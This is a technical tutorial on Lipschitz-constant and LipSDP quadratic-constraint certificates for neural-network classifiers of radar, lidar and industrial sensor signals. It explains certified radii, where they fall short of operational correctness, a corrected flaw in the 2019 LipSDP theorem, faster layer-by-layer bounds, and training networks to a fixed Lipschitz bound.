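# Lipschitz and quadratic-constraint certificates for neural networks in radar, lidar and industrial sensing

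## What a sensitivity bound certifies about a sensor classifier

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or within a set tolerance, as long as its input changes by less than a stated amount. One way to prove this is to bound the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how strongly the network can amplify a change in its input. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a mathematician at Bonn who introduced the condition behind it while working on Fourier series and differential equations. In 2013 and 2014, two groups showed that perturbations too small for a person to notice can change a trained classifier's answer, and one of them linked this weakness to very large bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant (Brau, Piras et al., *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026).

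Similar networks now interpret signals from radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), vibration sensors and infrared detectors. These sensors are noisy, they age, and other equipment interferes with them, so a guarantee that limits the effect of small input changes is appealing. Its value depends on which data are treated as the network's input.

### From the scene to the decision

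A sensor converts a physical quantity, such as temperature or speed, into an electrical signal, which an analog-to-digital converter turns into numbers for a processor to work on. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, use this chain as their model of a sensing system. A classifier adds three steps. Preprocessing filters and scales the data and cuts it into windows of fixed length, the network maps each window to one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the decision. In a vehicle or a drone, modules for sensor fusion, tracking and planning then act on the decision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, point out that a sensor error does physical harm only if it persists through these modules.

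Interference enters before the sensor takes a measurement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists fog, rain and snow, which scatter a lidar's light and thin out its returns; pulses from other lidars; and radar waves that bounce off several surfaces before reaching the antenna and produce ghost targets. Noise arises mostly in the sensor's own electronics. For example, a worn photodetector adds spurious points to a lidar scan.

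Drift also arises in the instrument, but it builds up over time. The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology limits *instrumental drift* to changes in the instrument itself, excluding the effect of any recognized outside influence. Engineers use the word more loosely. Possenti and colleagues, for example, also count calibration shifts caused by heat and vibration. Their list also includes faults in the sensor's embedded software, which corrupt the data after digitization and before the network runs.

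An attacker can tamper with a sensor's signal at the analog stage, where tampering is hard to rule out. Cryptography protects the digital link between two devices, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen stress that nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. If an attacker induces a false signal in the analog part, the later stages process it as a valid reading.

All of these disturbances change the list of numbers the network receives. If an undisturbed measurement would have produced the list x, the network receives x + δ. A certificate for the network is a statement about δ, but it does not establish how large δ becomes in heavy rain or after five years of service, which has to be determined through physics and testing. Some disturbances are inherently large. For example, a ghost target adds a whole extra object to the data.

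The guarantee covers the raw signal only if the bound includes preprocessing as part of the network. This is easy for a linear filter. However, the logarithm that radar engineers commonly apply to received power becomes arbitrarily steep near zero, and the output of a detection threshold jumps, so neither operation has a finite Lipschitz constant unless the designer restricts or replaces it.

### Norms, constants and the product bound

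A norm measures how small δ is by assigning a length to a list of numbers. The p-norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 2, this is the Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, the p-norm approaches the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute entry. The choice of norm matters for sensor data. If each of the 1,024 samples in a window is off by 0.01, the error has length 0.01 in the maximum norm and √1024 × 0.01 = 0.32 in the Euclidean norm.

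A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs u and v,

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖.

Strictly, the Lipschitz constant is the smallest number for which this inequality holds. Computations usually give a larger number, but any upper bound is enough for a certificate. The constant is global if the inequality holds for all inputs, and local if it holds only within some region, such as a ball around one measurement. A local constant is never larger than the global one and often gives a better certificate, but each region needs its own computation, and the guarantee applies only within that region.

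A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector, which cancels in the difference between two outputs. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Activation functions sit between the linear layers. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and has constant 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, corrected the constant of the sigmoid to 1/4 and that of the softmax to 1/2, where earlier papers had given 1 for both. Overestimating a constant leaves a certificate valid but makes it weaker.

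Layers in sequence multiply. If f comes first and g second, then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖u − v‖.

Repeating the step through a ReLU network gives the product bound, which is the product of the spectral norms of all layers and an upper bound on L. It takes little compute, even for very large networks. But the bound is calculated as if the direction one layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose a layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, a ReLU follows, and the next layer multiplies the same coordinates by 0.1 and 10. The two scalings cancel, so the true constant is 1, while the product bound is 100.

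In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) estimated how loose their layer-by-layer bound was on a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the bound was about 40 times the global Lipschitz constant, which was 1.13 times the local one. Both ratios are approximate because the true constants were estimated from the steepest gradients found by search. Nearly all of the slack therefore came from multiplying the layers' constants together, and very little from using one constant for all inputs. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) dismissed the product bound as trivial and used quadratic constraints to compute a tighter one. The alternative is to control the constant during training, which reduced Tsuzuku and colleagues' ratio from about 40 to 1.42. Many later designs hold every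 layer's constant to at most 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

### Deriving the certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores, y the class with the highest score and j any other class. The margin M is the highest score minus the second highest, so the gap between y and j is at least M. If the input changes by δ, and the scores of y and j change by a and b, the gap between them changes by a − b.

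1. The numbers a and b are two entries of the vector F(x + δ) − F(x). Hence a² + b² is at most the squared length of that vector, which is at most L²‖δ‖².
2. For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the right side exceeds the left by (a + b)². It follows that |a − b| ≤ √2 L‖δ‖.
3. The new gap is therefore at least M − √2 L‖δ‖. It stays positive, for every rival class j, as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

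The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this version in 2018. The factor √2 is for the Euclidean norm and covers the worst case, in which the winning score falls by as much as the rival score rises. With the maximum norm for both inputs and scores, the factor is 2.

With L = 1 and top scores of 2.1 and 0.7, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4 / 1.414, or about 0.99. At worst, a change of that size lowers the top score by 0.7 and raises the runner-up by 0.7, so they tie at 1.4. If the only available bound on L were 40, the same scores would give a radius of 0.025. The radius is in the units of the scaled input. A change of length 0.99 could be about 0.03 in every sample of a 1,024-sample window, or 0.99 in a single sample.

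A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network classified a small colour photograph with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Once L is known, computing the radius takes a single run of the network, so the method suits sensors that must deliver an answer many times a second.

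### Agreement with itself

The theorem states that the network predicts the same class at x + δ as at x for every δ shorter than the radius. It does not involve the true class, so both predictions could be wrong.

In service, the undisturbed reading is unavailable, so an operator has to apply the theorem to the reading that arrived. If the undisturbed reading lies within the certified radius of that reading, the network would have classified both alike. Whether it lies within that radius depends on the sensor. In the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the certificate is sound but not complete: a positive result guarantees stability, but a negative result leaves open whether a harmful perturbation exists.

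A sensitivity bound can certify that a classifier is stable even when the classifier is useless. For example, a constant classifier that monitors bearings and always returns a score of 1 for "healthy" and 0 for "worn" has L = 0 and a margin of 1, so its certified radius is infinite. No sensor noise or tampering can change its output, but it misses every worn bearing. If 99 bearings in 100 are healthy, its certified accuracy is 99% at every radius.

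The example is extreme, but training for large radii makes a network more like it. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when the required radius is very large, and they describe their method as interpolating between an ordinary network and a constant one. On photographs of house numbers, their training lowered accuracy on undisturbed images from about 98.3% to 96.4% and gave more than half of the test images a radius above 0.029. A variant with a slightly different architecture raised the median radius above 0.08 but lowered accuracy to 86%.

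A network that is sensitive to its input and accurate on average can still misclassify a particular reading. Suppose the scores are again 2.1 and 0.7, but the class with 0.7 is the true one. The radius is still 0.99, and the certificate now guarantees that the network remains wrong for every input within that distance. Brau and colleagues make the same point in their tutorial, and add that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer while the system runs.

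Researchers usually deal with this by using labels. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but sets the radius to zero wherever the prediction is wrong. The usual benchmark figure, certified robust accuracy, is the share of test samples that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. This is a sensible measure for a labelled test set, but a deployed radar has no labels, so it can compute only the radius without the correction for wrong predictions.

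Even when a prediction is correct and has a large certified radius, the network can be wrong elsewhere inside the certified ball, because the true class may change there. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with 87% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.4 in the maximum norm. They altered digits within that radius until people read them as a different digit. The network agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand. These disagreements were consistent with the certificate, which guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the radius. They also proved that constructing a distance measure that always respects the true classes is as hard as solving the classification task itself,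 so choosing a different norm does not solve the problem in general.

Suppose a network classifies a reading of an empty road as "clear" with a certified radius of 0.99, and a distant pedestrian adds an echo of length 0.5 to that reading. The certificate then proves that the network will miss the pedestrian. A larger radius is an advantage only if no change within it should alter the classification.

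### Other ways to verify a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each input number with a range and passes the ranges through the layers, which gives fast but wide limits on the scores around one input. Linear bound propagation uses linear upper and lower bounds instead, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation. Exact search splits the problem into cases and, if it finishes, gives either a proof or a counterexample. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the search time can grow very quickly with network size. α,β-CROWN, which won the 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), combines linear bounds with such a search. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. As *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains, it certifies a radius for the voting classifier, with a failure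 probability the user chooses. Bound propagation and search can also check properties other than stability that can be written as constraints on the network's inputs and outputs.

### Operational correctness

An operator needs a sensor system to be operationally correct, meaning that it gives the right output for the true state of the world, throughout the operating domain and at the required error rate. The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the system is specified to work, for example a range of distances, temperatures and weather. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, likewise defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, as cited by Possenti and colleagues. A Lipschitz certificate compares one output of the network with another rather than with the correct value.

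The distance between the two can be closed, at least in principle. An argument from a certified radius to operational correctness needs four further premises:

1. The network gives the right answer on a set of reference measurements.
2. Real noise, drift, interference and tampering move the input by less than the certified radius, in the norm that the certificate uses.
3. The right answer is the same everywhere within that radius.
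4. The reference measurements, together with the certified regions around them, cover enough of the operating domain to meet the required error rate.

None of these four premises follows from a bound on L. Premise 1 requires labelled data, premise 2 a model of the sensor and its surroundings, premise 3 knowledge of the smallest signal difference between two situations that call for different answers, and premise 4 a description of the operating domain that someone can check against the data. Safety regulators ask whether the system does its job, so the value of a sensitivity proof to them depends on how many of the four premises its users can support with evidence, and for which sensors.

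## LipSDP: bounding a network with quadratic constraints

The product bound is loose because it ignores whether the directions one layer stretches most are also the ones the next layer stretches most. A bound twice as large as necessary halves the certified radius at every reading. LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, removes much of this slack by analyzing all layers together. A tighter L makes it easier to show that real noise and interference stay below the certified radius.

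### What the product bound leaves out

Suppose a detector's response rises in proportion to the signal and then saturates. A small network that behaves this way is

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1).

The network's output is 0 for negative x, equals x when x is between 0 and 1, and is 1 for larger x. The first weight matrix W₀ is a column with entries 1 and 1, the biases are 0 and −1, and the second weight matrix W₁ is a row with entries 1 and −1. Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound on the Lipschitz constant is 2, although the slope of the output never exceeds 1.

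W₀ passes any change in x equally to both neurons, and W₁ subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The product bound holds for any activation with the same Lipschitz constant as the ReLU, which is 1, including activations that turn equal changes in their inputs into different changes in their outputs. The absolute value is such an activation. With the same weights and biases, it gives |x| − |x − 1|, which rises from −1 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The slope there is 2, so the product bound is exact for this activation.

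Any improvement must therefore use a property of the ReLU that the product bound ignores. Syed and Hu (2025) identify this property in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. The slope of a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh always lies between 0 and 1, so the output never falls when the input rises.

### From one neuron to a matrix inequality

Control theorists have long handled a nonlinear part of a system by replacing it with inequalities that its inputs and outputs satisfy. Anything proved from the inequalities also holds for the system. LipSDP treats a neural network's activation functions the same way.

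Take one neuron and two different inputs to it. Let d be the difference between the inputs and e the difference between the outputs. If the slope lies between 0 and 1, then e lies between 0 and d. The numbers e and d − e therefore never have opposite signs, and

e(d − e) ≥ 0.

This is an incremental quadratic constraint, meaning a quadratic inequality on differences. The absolute value violates it, because when its input moves from −1 to 0, d is 1 and e is −1, so the product is −2. For an activation with slopes between α and β, the same reasoning gives (e − αd)(βd − e) ≥ 0.

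A network with one hidden layer has the form f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, where φ applies the activation to every neuron. We want to find a number ρ such that the squared change in the output is at most ρ times the squared change in the input.

1. Each neuron i has its own constraint. Multiply it by 2tᵢ, where tᵢ is any non-negative number, and add the results. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers tᵢ, and d and e are now vectors, the sum is 2dᵀTe − 2eᵀTe ≥ 0.
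2. If the network's input changes by Δ, the biases cancel, so d = W₀Δ and the output changes by W₁e.
3. Look for ρ and T such that, for all vectors Δ and e,

‖W₁e‖² − ρ‖Δ‖² + (2ΔᵀW₀ᵀTe − 2eᵀTe) ≤ 0.

4. For every e that the activations can produce, the bracket is at least 0. The rest of the left side is then at most 0, which means ‖W₁e‖² ≤ ρ‖Δ‖².

The left side in step 3 is a quadratic expression in Δ and e, so the condition is a matrix inequality:

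```
[ −ρI        W₀ᵀT        ]
[ TW₀    −2T + W₁ᵀW₁     ]  ⪯ 0
```

The sign ⪯ 0 means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns ρ and T enter linearly, so this is a linear matrix inequality, and finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program. A solver can find the global minimum, which gives the Lipschitz bound L = √ρ. The bound may still be too large, because step 3 requires the inequality to hold for every e that satisfies the constraints, including some that the network cannot produce.

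### The saturating sensor by hand

For the saturating sensor, choose T = I. Then −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ has −1 in every entry, and the condition becomes

```
[ −ρ    1    1 ]
[  1   −1   −1 ]
[  1   −1   −1 ]  ⪯ 0
```

With an input change δ and activation changes a and b, the quadratic expression for this matrix is

−ρδ² + 2δ(a + b) − (a + b)² = (1 − ρ)δ² − (δ − a − b)².

At ρ = 1 the first term vanishes and the second is never positive, so L = 1. This bound is exact because the response rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1. It doubles every certified radius compared with the product bound. However, the inequality holds with no slack, so rounding errors in the solver matter for larger networks.

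The biases do not appear in the matrix, so the bound covers every network with these weights. Swapping the two biases gives relu(x − 1) − relu(x), which falls from 0 to −1 as the signal grows instead of rising from 0 to 1. The certificate is still L = 1, so the bound does not distinguish a correct response from a reversed one.

Ignoring the biases can also make the bound loose. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) returns x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. With other biases, the same weights give relu(x + 1) − relu(1 − x), which has slope 2 between −1 and 1. LipSDP returns 2 because its bound must hold for both networks, which here is no better than the product bound.

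### Deeper networks

Each further hidden layer adds its own constraints and multipliers. With two hidden layers the condition is

```
[ −ρI     W₀ᵀT₁          0          ]
[ T₁W₀    −2T₁         W₁ᵀT₂        ]
[  0      T₂W₁     −2T₂ + W₂ᵀW₂     ]  ⪯ 0
```

and the pattern continues for any depth. The solver chooses all the multipliers jointly, so it can take account of which directions one layer passes to the next. Syed and Hu show that the product bound corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers in this inequality. LipSDP searches over all choices, so it never gives a worse result.

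Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP on classifiers of handwritten digits with five hidden layers and over 97% accuracy. It gave tighter bounds than the two earlier methods that could handle such networks. They compared its bounds with the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, and concluded that the true constants lie very close to that norm.

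For ReLU networks, this yardstick can exceed the true Lipschitz constant. In the network that returns x, the product W₁W₀ is 2, while the true constant is 1. LipSDP's bound still cannot fall below the yardstick, because it must also hold for an activation that leaves its input unchanged, whose slopes are between 0 and 1 too. A LipSDP bound close to the yardstick therefore shows that these constraints can't tighten it much further, but not that it is close to the true constant.

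### A false theorem and its repair

The 2019 paper offered three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, as above, and LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of neurons. The idea behind the pairs was that all neurons apply the same function, so the slope between one neuron's point on the curve and another's must also lie between 0 and 1. For neurons i and j, the paper claimed that

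(eᵢ − eⱼ)((dᵢ − dⱼ) − (eᵢ − eⱼ)) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, a paper mainly about training networks to a chosen bound, showed that this is false. Let the input of one ReLU move from −1.5 to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The claimed inequality then has the left side −1 × (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper works with twice this expression and prints −2 where the value is −3, but only the sign matters.)

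The slope argument holds for the values of two neurons at a single input, but the proof makes a mistake in extending it to changes in those values. The proof shifts each neuron's activation function so that its starting point lies at the origin. The argument requires both neurons to apply the same function, but they usually start from different points, so their shifted functions differ.

Certificates based on the 2019 condition with coupled multipliers can be badly wrong. Pauli and colleagues built a network of two tanh neurons that approximates a cosine, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1, yet the condition held for any positive L. The condition also fails for the saturating sensor. If T has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), then TW₀ is zero and −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ equals −T, so the matrix inequality holds even with ρ = 0. This would wrongly imply that the sensor's output never changes and that every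 certified radius is infinite.

Keeping T diagonal fixes the error, and this section derived the condition that way. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer already use a diagonal T, so the error does not affect the comparisons on handwritten digits. But it casts doubt on the paper's remark that the fully coupled version gave bounds almost equal to the yardstick, because a bound derived from false constraints can be too small.

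Coupling can still help if the constraints are valid. In *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) derived every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. The layer passes on positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, so it is linear once the signs of its neurons' inputs are known. An incremental constraint compares two inputs to the layer, which allows 4ⁿ combinations of signs for n neurons. For each combination, a proposed constraint becomes a quadratic expression in non-negative numbers. The constraint is valid exactly when none of these expressions can be negative.

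On a network with three hidden neurons in two layers, ordinary LipSDP with diagonal multipliers gave L = 1.2528, and the complete set of multipliers lowered this to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million randomly sampled pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the new bound is exact to the digits shown. The product of the three spectral norms is 2.53, and ordinary LipSDP removed most of the excess in that bound. The valid coupling in the complete set enlarged the certified radius by a further 6%.

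The computing time rose from 0.3 to 3.6 seconds. Three neurons give 64 sign combinations, but thirty give more than 10¹⁸, so the complete set is usable only on very small networks. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also derived a valid family of constraints on pairs of neurons that needs less computation, but on this example it left the bound at 1.2528.

### Activations that sort

Many 1-Lipschitz networks use activations that sort their inputs. GroupSort divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two. Sorting only rearranges values, so it does not shrink a signal as a ReLU does when it sets values to zero. But each output depends on several inputs, so the single-neuron constraint e(d − e) ≥ 0 no longer applies.

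One workaround is to write MaxMin with ReLUs, since the maximum of x₁ and x₂ is x₂ + relu(x₁ − x₂), and the minimum is x₂ − relu(x₂ − x₁). Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*, showed that LipSDP then returns ρ = 2 for a single MaxMin, which is a Lipschitz bound of 1.41, although the true constant is 1. The ReLU constraints do not capture that the two ReLUs receive opposite inputs.

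The constraints for activations that sort values within groups use two properties of sorting. Sorting two lists never increases the distance between them, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. The distance property is an inequality, so its multiplier must be non-negative, while the sum property is an equality, so its multipliers can have either sign. Similar constraints cover the Householder activation, which reflects a group of values across a plane if they lie on one side of it. MaxMin is a special case of this activation.

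The table gives their results for MaxMin classifiers of handwritten digits, in the Euclidean norm. Each sampled value is the steepest slope found among 200,000 random inputs, so the true Lipschitz constant is at least that large.

| Layers and units per layer | Sampled lower bound | SDP with sorting constraints | SDP with MaxMin as ReLUs | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.9 | 23.5 |
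| 5 layers, 64 units | 232 | 387 | 623 | 521 |
| 8 layers, 64 units | 258 | 722 | 1,684 | 1,241 |
| 18 layers, 64 units | 524 | 22,842 | none reported | 84,384 |

For the smallest network, checking every possible sorting pattern gave an upper bound of 22.0, so the SDP bound was within 3% of it. Writing MaxMin as ReLUs gave a looser bound than the product bound on five of the eight networks with reported results, including all four with more than two layers. For the deepest network in the table, even the best bound is 44 times the sampled value. Either the bound is very loose or the sampling missed much steeper regions, and the data do not show which, but the certified radii are tiny in both cases.

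Sensor specifications often limit the error of each sample, so the bound should use the maximum norm. Multiplying any Euclidean bound by the square root of the number of inputs converts it to this norm. This factor is 28 for these images and 32 for a window of 1,024 samples. For one score of the smallest network, the conversion gave a bound of 633, an SDP built for the maximum norm gave 203, and the search through all patterns gave 153.

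### Local bounds and one-sided constants

A global bound has to allow each neuron the full range of slopes. Over a limited range of inputs the slope usually varies less. The slope of tanh lies between 0.07 and 0.42 for inputs between 1 and 2, and a ReLU whose input stays positive has slope 1 throughout. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, use this to bound the local Lipschitz constant:

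1. Choose a box of inputs around the reading.
2. Pass the box through the layers by linear bound propagation, which gives a range for the input of every neuron.
3. Find the smallest slope α and the largest slope β of each neuron over its range, and use the constraint (e − αd)(βd − e) ≥ 0.
4. Solve the same kind of SDP as before.

The ranges in step 2 depend on the biases, so a local bound can use information that the global bound does not. LipSDP gave a global bound of 2 for the network relu(x) − relu(−x). If x stays between 0.1 and 1, the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so the local bound is exactly 1. The certified radius cannot extend past the edge of the box, however small the local constant is.

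A strong local certificate can be misleading, because the detector may have stopped responding to the signal. In the saturating sensor, both neurons are on for x between 2 and 3 and their changes cancel, so the local Lipschitz constant is 0 and the certificate is at its strongest.

The same SDP can certify other properties, provided they take the form of an incremental quadratic constraint on the whole network. One is a bound on the one-sided Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number b such that

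(f(u) − f(v))ᵀ(u − v) ≤ b‖u − v‖² for all inputs u and v.

Unlike L, b can be negative. For f(x) = −5x, L is 5 and b is −5. When f describes how fast a system's state changes, a negative b means that any two trajectories of the system approach each other, which a bound on L alone cannot show. The definition requires as many outputs as inputs, so it suits models of a system's motion better than classifiers.

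A network f with one input and one output is monotone (never decreasing) if −f has a one-sided Lipschitz constant of at most 0. The global SDP cannot prove that the saturating sensor's output never falls, because the upside-down response has the same weights. A local SDP can prove it for all x ≥ 0, where the first neuron is always active. Monotonicity is closer to what a user wants from a detector than a small L is, because it rules out the upside-down response.

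### What the bounds cost

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is NP-hard. LipSDP computes an upper bound in polynomial time, but the time rises steeply with the number of neurons. Using one multiplier per neuron on a nine-core computer with 16 GB of memory, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 28 seconds for a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and 735 seconds for one of 3,000. Tripling the number of neurons multiplied the time by 26, which is close to cubic growth. With a single multiplier for the whole layer, the larger network still took 473 seconds.

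Classifiers for raw signals easily exceed these sizes. Many of them use convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the signal. LipSDP can treat such a layer as one large weight matrix, but 16 filters applied to a window of 1,024 samples produce about 16,000 neurons. If solving time grows cubically from the 2019 timings, one such layer would take more than a day, and the problem might not fit in memory.

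One remedy is to cut the network into pieces, bound each piece and multiply the results. Fazlyab and colleagues cut a network of 500 layers, with 100 neurons each, into pieces of five layers. The computation took about 12 minutes with one multiplier per neuron and four minutes with one per layer. But each cut brings back the weakness of the product bound, because no information about directions passes from one piece to the next. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) proves the limiting case, in which splitting LipSDP into an independent problem for every layer gives exactly the product of the spectral norms.

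Sparsity methods avoid this loss. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so most entries of the large matrix are zero. Chordal decomposition uses this pattern to replace the large inequality with many small, overlapping ones while keeping the full layer-by-layer structure. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) note in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that the number of small inequalities still grows with depth, and that they must be solved together.

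ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani (2024, *ECLipsE*), works through the network one layer at a time and passes a matrix forward. The product bound passes only a number. Start with M₀ = I. At layer k, choose a diagonal matrix of multipliers Λₖ and compute

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Λₖ − ΛₖWₖMₖ⁻¹WₖᵀΛₖ,

which must have only positive eigenvalues. If W is the last weight matrix and M the last matrix in this sequence, the bound on L² is the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹Wᵀ. Every permitted choice of the Λₖ gives a valid bound, and the methods differ in how they choose.

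At each layer, ECLipsE solves a small SDP that takes the next layer's weights into account. Its memory use does not grow with depth, and its running time grows in proportion to depth. Wang and colleagues say its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The ECLipsE paper also presents ECLipsE-Fast, which replaces the SDP with a formula that sets every multiplier in the layer to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WₖMₖ⁻¹Wₖᵀ.

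On the saturating sensor, the formula gives both neurons the multiplier ½. The matrix M₁ then has the value ½ in the direction where both neurons change equally and 1 in the direction where they change oppositely. W₁ responds only to opposite changes, so the bound is √(2/1) = 1.41. Larger multipliers would tighten the bound by raising the value for opposite changes towards 2. They would lower the value only for equal changes, which do not affect the output of W₁. ECLipsE-Fast does not find this improvement because its formula does not involve the next layer.

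Syed and Hu generalized the formula in 2025. Their ECLipsE-SN multiplies the ECLipsE-Fast choice by a number c between 0 and 2. For the saturating sensor, this gives a bound of √(2/c), which approaches the exact value as c approaches 2. Other variants replace the eigenvalue computation with sums of matrix entries, or shift the matrix before bounding it. None of them needs an SDP solver, and since all the bounds are valid, a user can compute several and keep the smallest.

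The gains over ECLipsE-Fast are modest. On four three-layer digit classifiers, the best variant lowered the bound by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.79 to 17.32. On a random network of 100 layers with 100 neurons each, the best variant lowered it from 74.57 to 67.64. The best variant differed between the two groups of networks. Setting c to 1.3 helped on the digit classifiers but made the bound worse on the random networks, so a user has to search for a good value each time.

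| Method | Computation | Bound for the saturating sensor | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | one spectral norm per layer | 2 | all interaction between layers |
| ECLipsE-Fast | one formula per layer | 1.41 | any regard for the next layer |
| ECLipsE-SN with c = 1.9 | one formula per layer, repeated to find c | 1.03 | separate multipliers for neurons |
| ECLipsE | one small SDP per layer | 1 | joint choice of multipliers across layers |
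| LipSDP | one SDP for all neurons | 1 | any use of the biases |

EP-LipSDP, which Wang and colleagues also review, rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue optimization problem with the same optimal bound. Simpler gradient-based algorithms can then solve it with much less memory than a standard SDP solver needs. The resulting bound is as tight as LipSDP's if the algorithm reaches the optimum, but computing it takes more time and memory than using the formulas.

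For local bounds, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) combines the layer-by-layer approach with slope ranges for each neuron. It proves that the small problem at every layer has a solution if no neuron's slope range includes both negative and positive values. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh meet this condition.

A neural network that processes sensor readings in a drone or a vehicle often feeds a controller, whose actions change the next reading. For such loops, Wang and colleagues bound how much two runs of the whole system can differ, relative to the difference between the disturbances that drive them. Their most detailed condition includes every neuron. The one that takes the least computation replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound, which discards any information about how the network and the rest of the system interact. As a compromise, they use one of the fast methods to fix the multipliers of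 all layers but the last, and keep only the last two layers in the final inequality.

For a network of 50 layers with 100 neurons each, attached to a system that contributes 10 variables, the most detailed condition is an inequality for a matrix with 5,010 rows. The matrix for the compromise has 210 rows, and the one that takes the least computation has 110. The tightness of the compromise depends on the method that supplies the earlier multipliers. A loose bound, such as the one from ECLipsE-Fast, usually makes the result for the whole loop more conservative, and may not be enough to prove that a stable system is stable.

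## Heartbeat and muscle sensors: networks trained to a fixed bound

LipSDP and faster related methods measure the steepness of already-trained networks. If a network is steep relative to its margins, even an exact measurement gives small certified radii. Ordinary training favours steep networks. It usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, training can keep lowering this loss just by scaling up the scores, which also makes the network steeper. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) proves that the Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

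Scaling up the scores can lower the loss on correctly classified data, but it leaves every certified radius unchanged. Training with a fixed L prevents this scaling, so the loss on those data can fall only if the margins grow, which enlarges the radii.

### Ways to hold the bound during training

The most direct way to train a network to a fixed bound is to impose the LipSDP inequality as a constraint. The inequality is linear in its unknowns when the weights are fixed. During training the weights are unknown too, so the entry TW₀ is a product of two unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* changes variables to make the inequality convex again, and alternates between gradient steps on the weights and an SDP. On handwritten digits this gave a Lipschitz bound of 9.8 with 97.1% accuracy, compared with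 140.6 and 96.5% for ordinary training. The computation needed for the SDP grows with the cube of the number of neurons. A version that needs less computation checks each layer only in randomly drawn directions, so its bound holds only with high probability.

Other methods act on each layer separately. A penalty in the loss can push every weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, but Brau and colleagues note that it competes with the classification loss, so the bound holds only approximately. Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its spectral norm, which makes the product bound equal to 1. It takes little computation, but the product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant, so the method can scale a network down more than necessary. It would halve the response of the saturating sensor, whose true Lipschitz constant was already 1.

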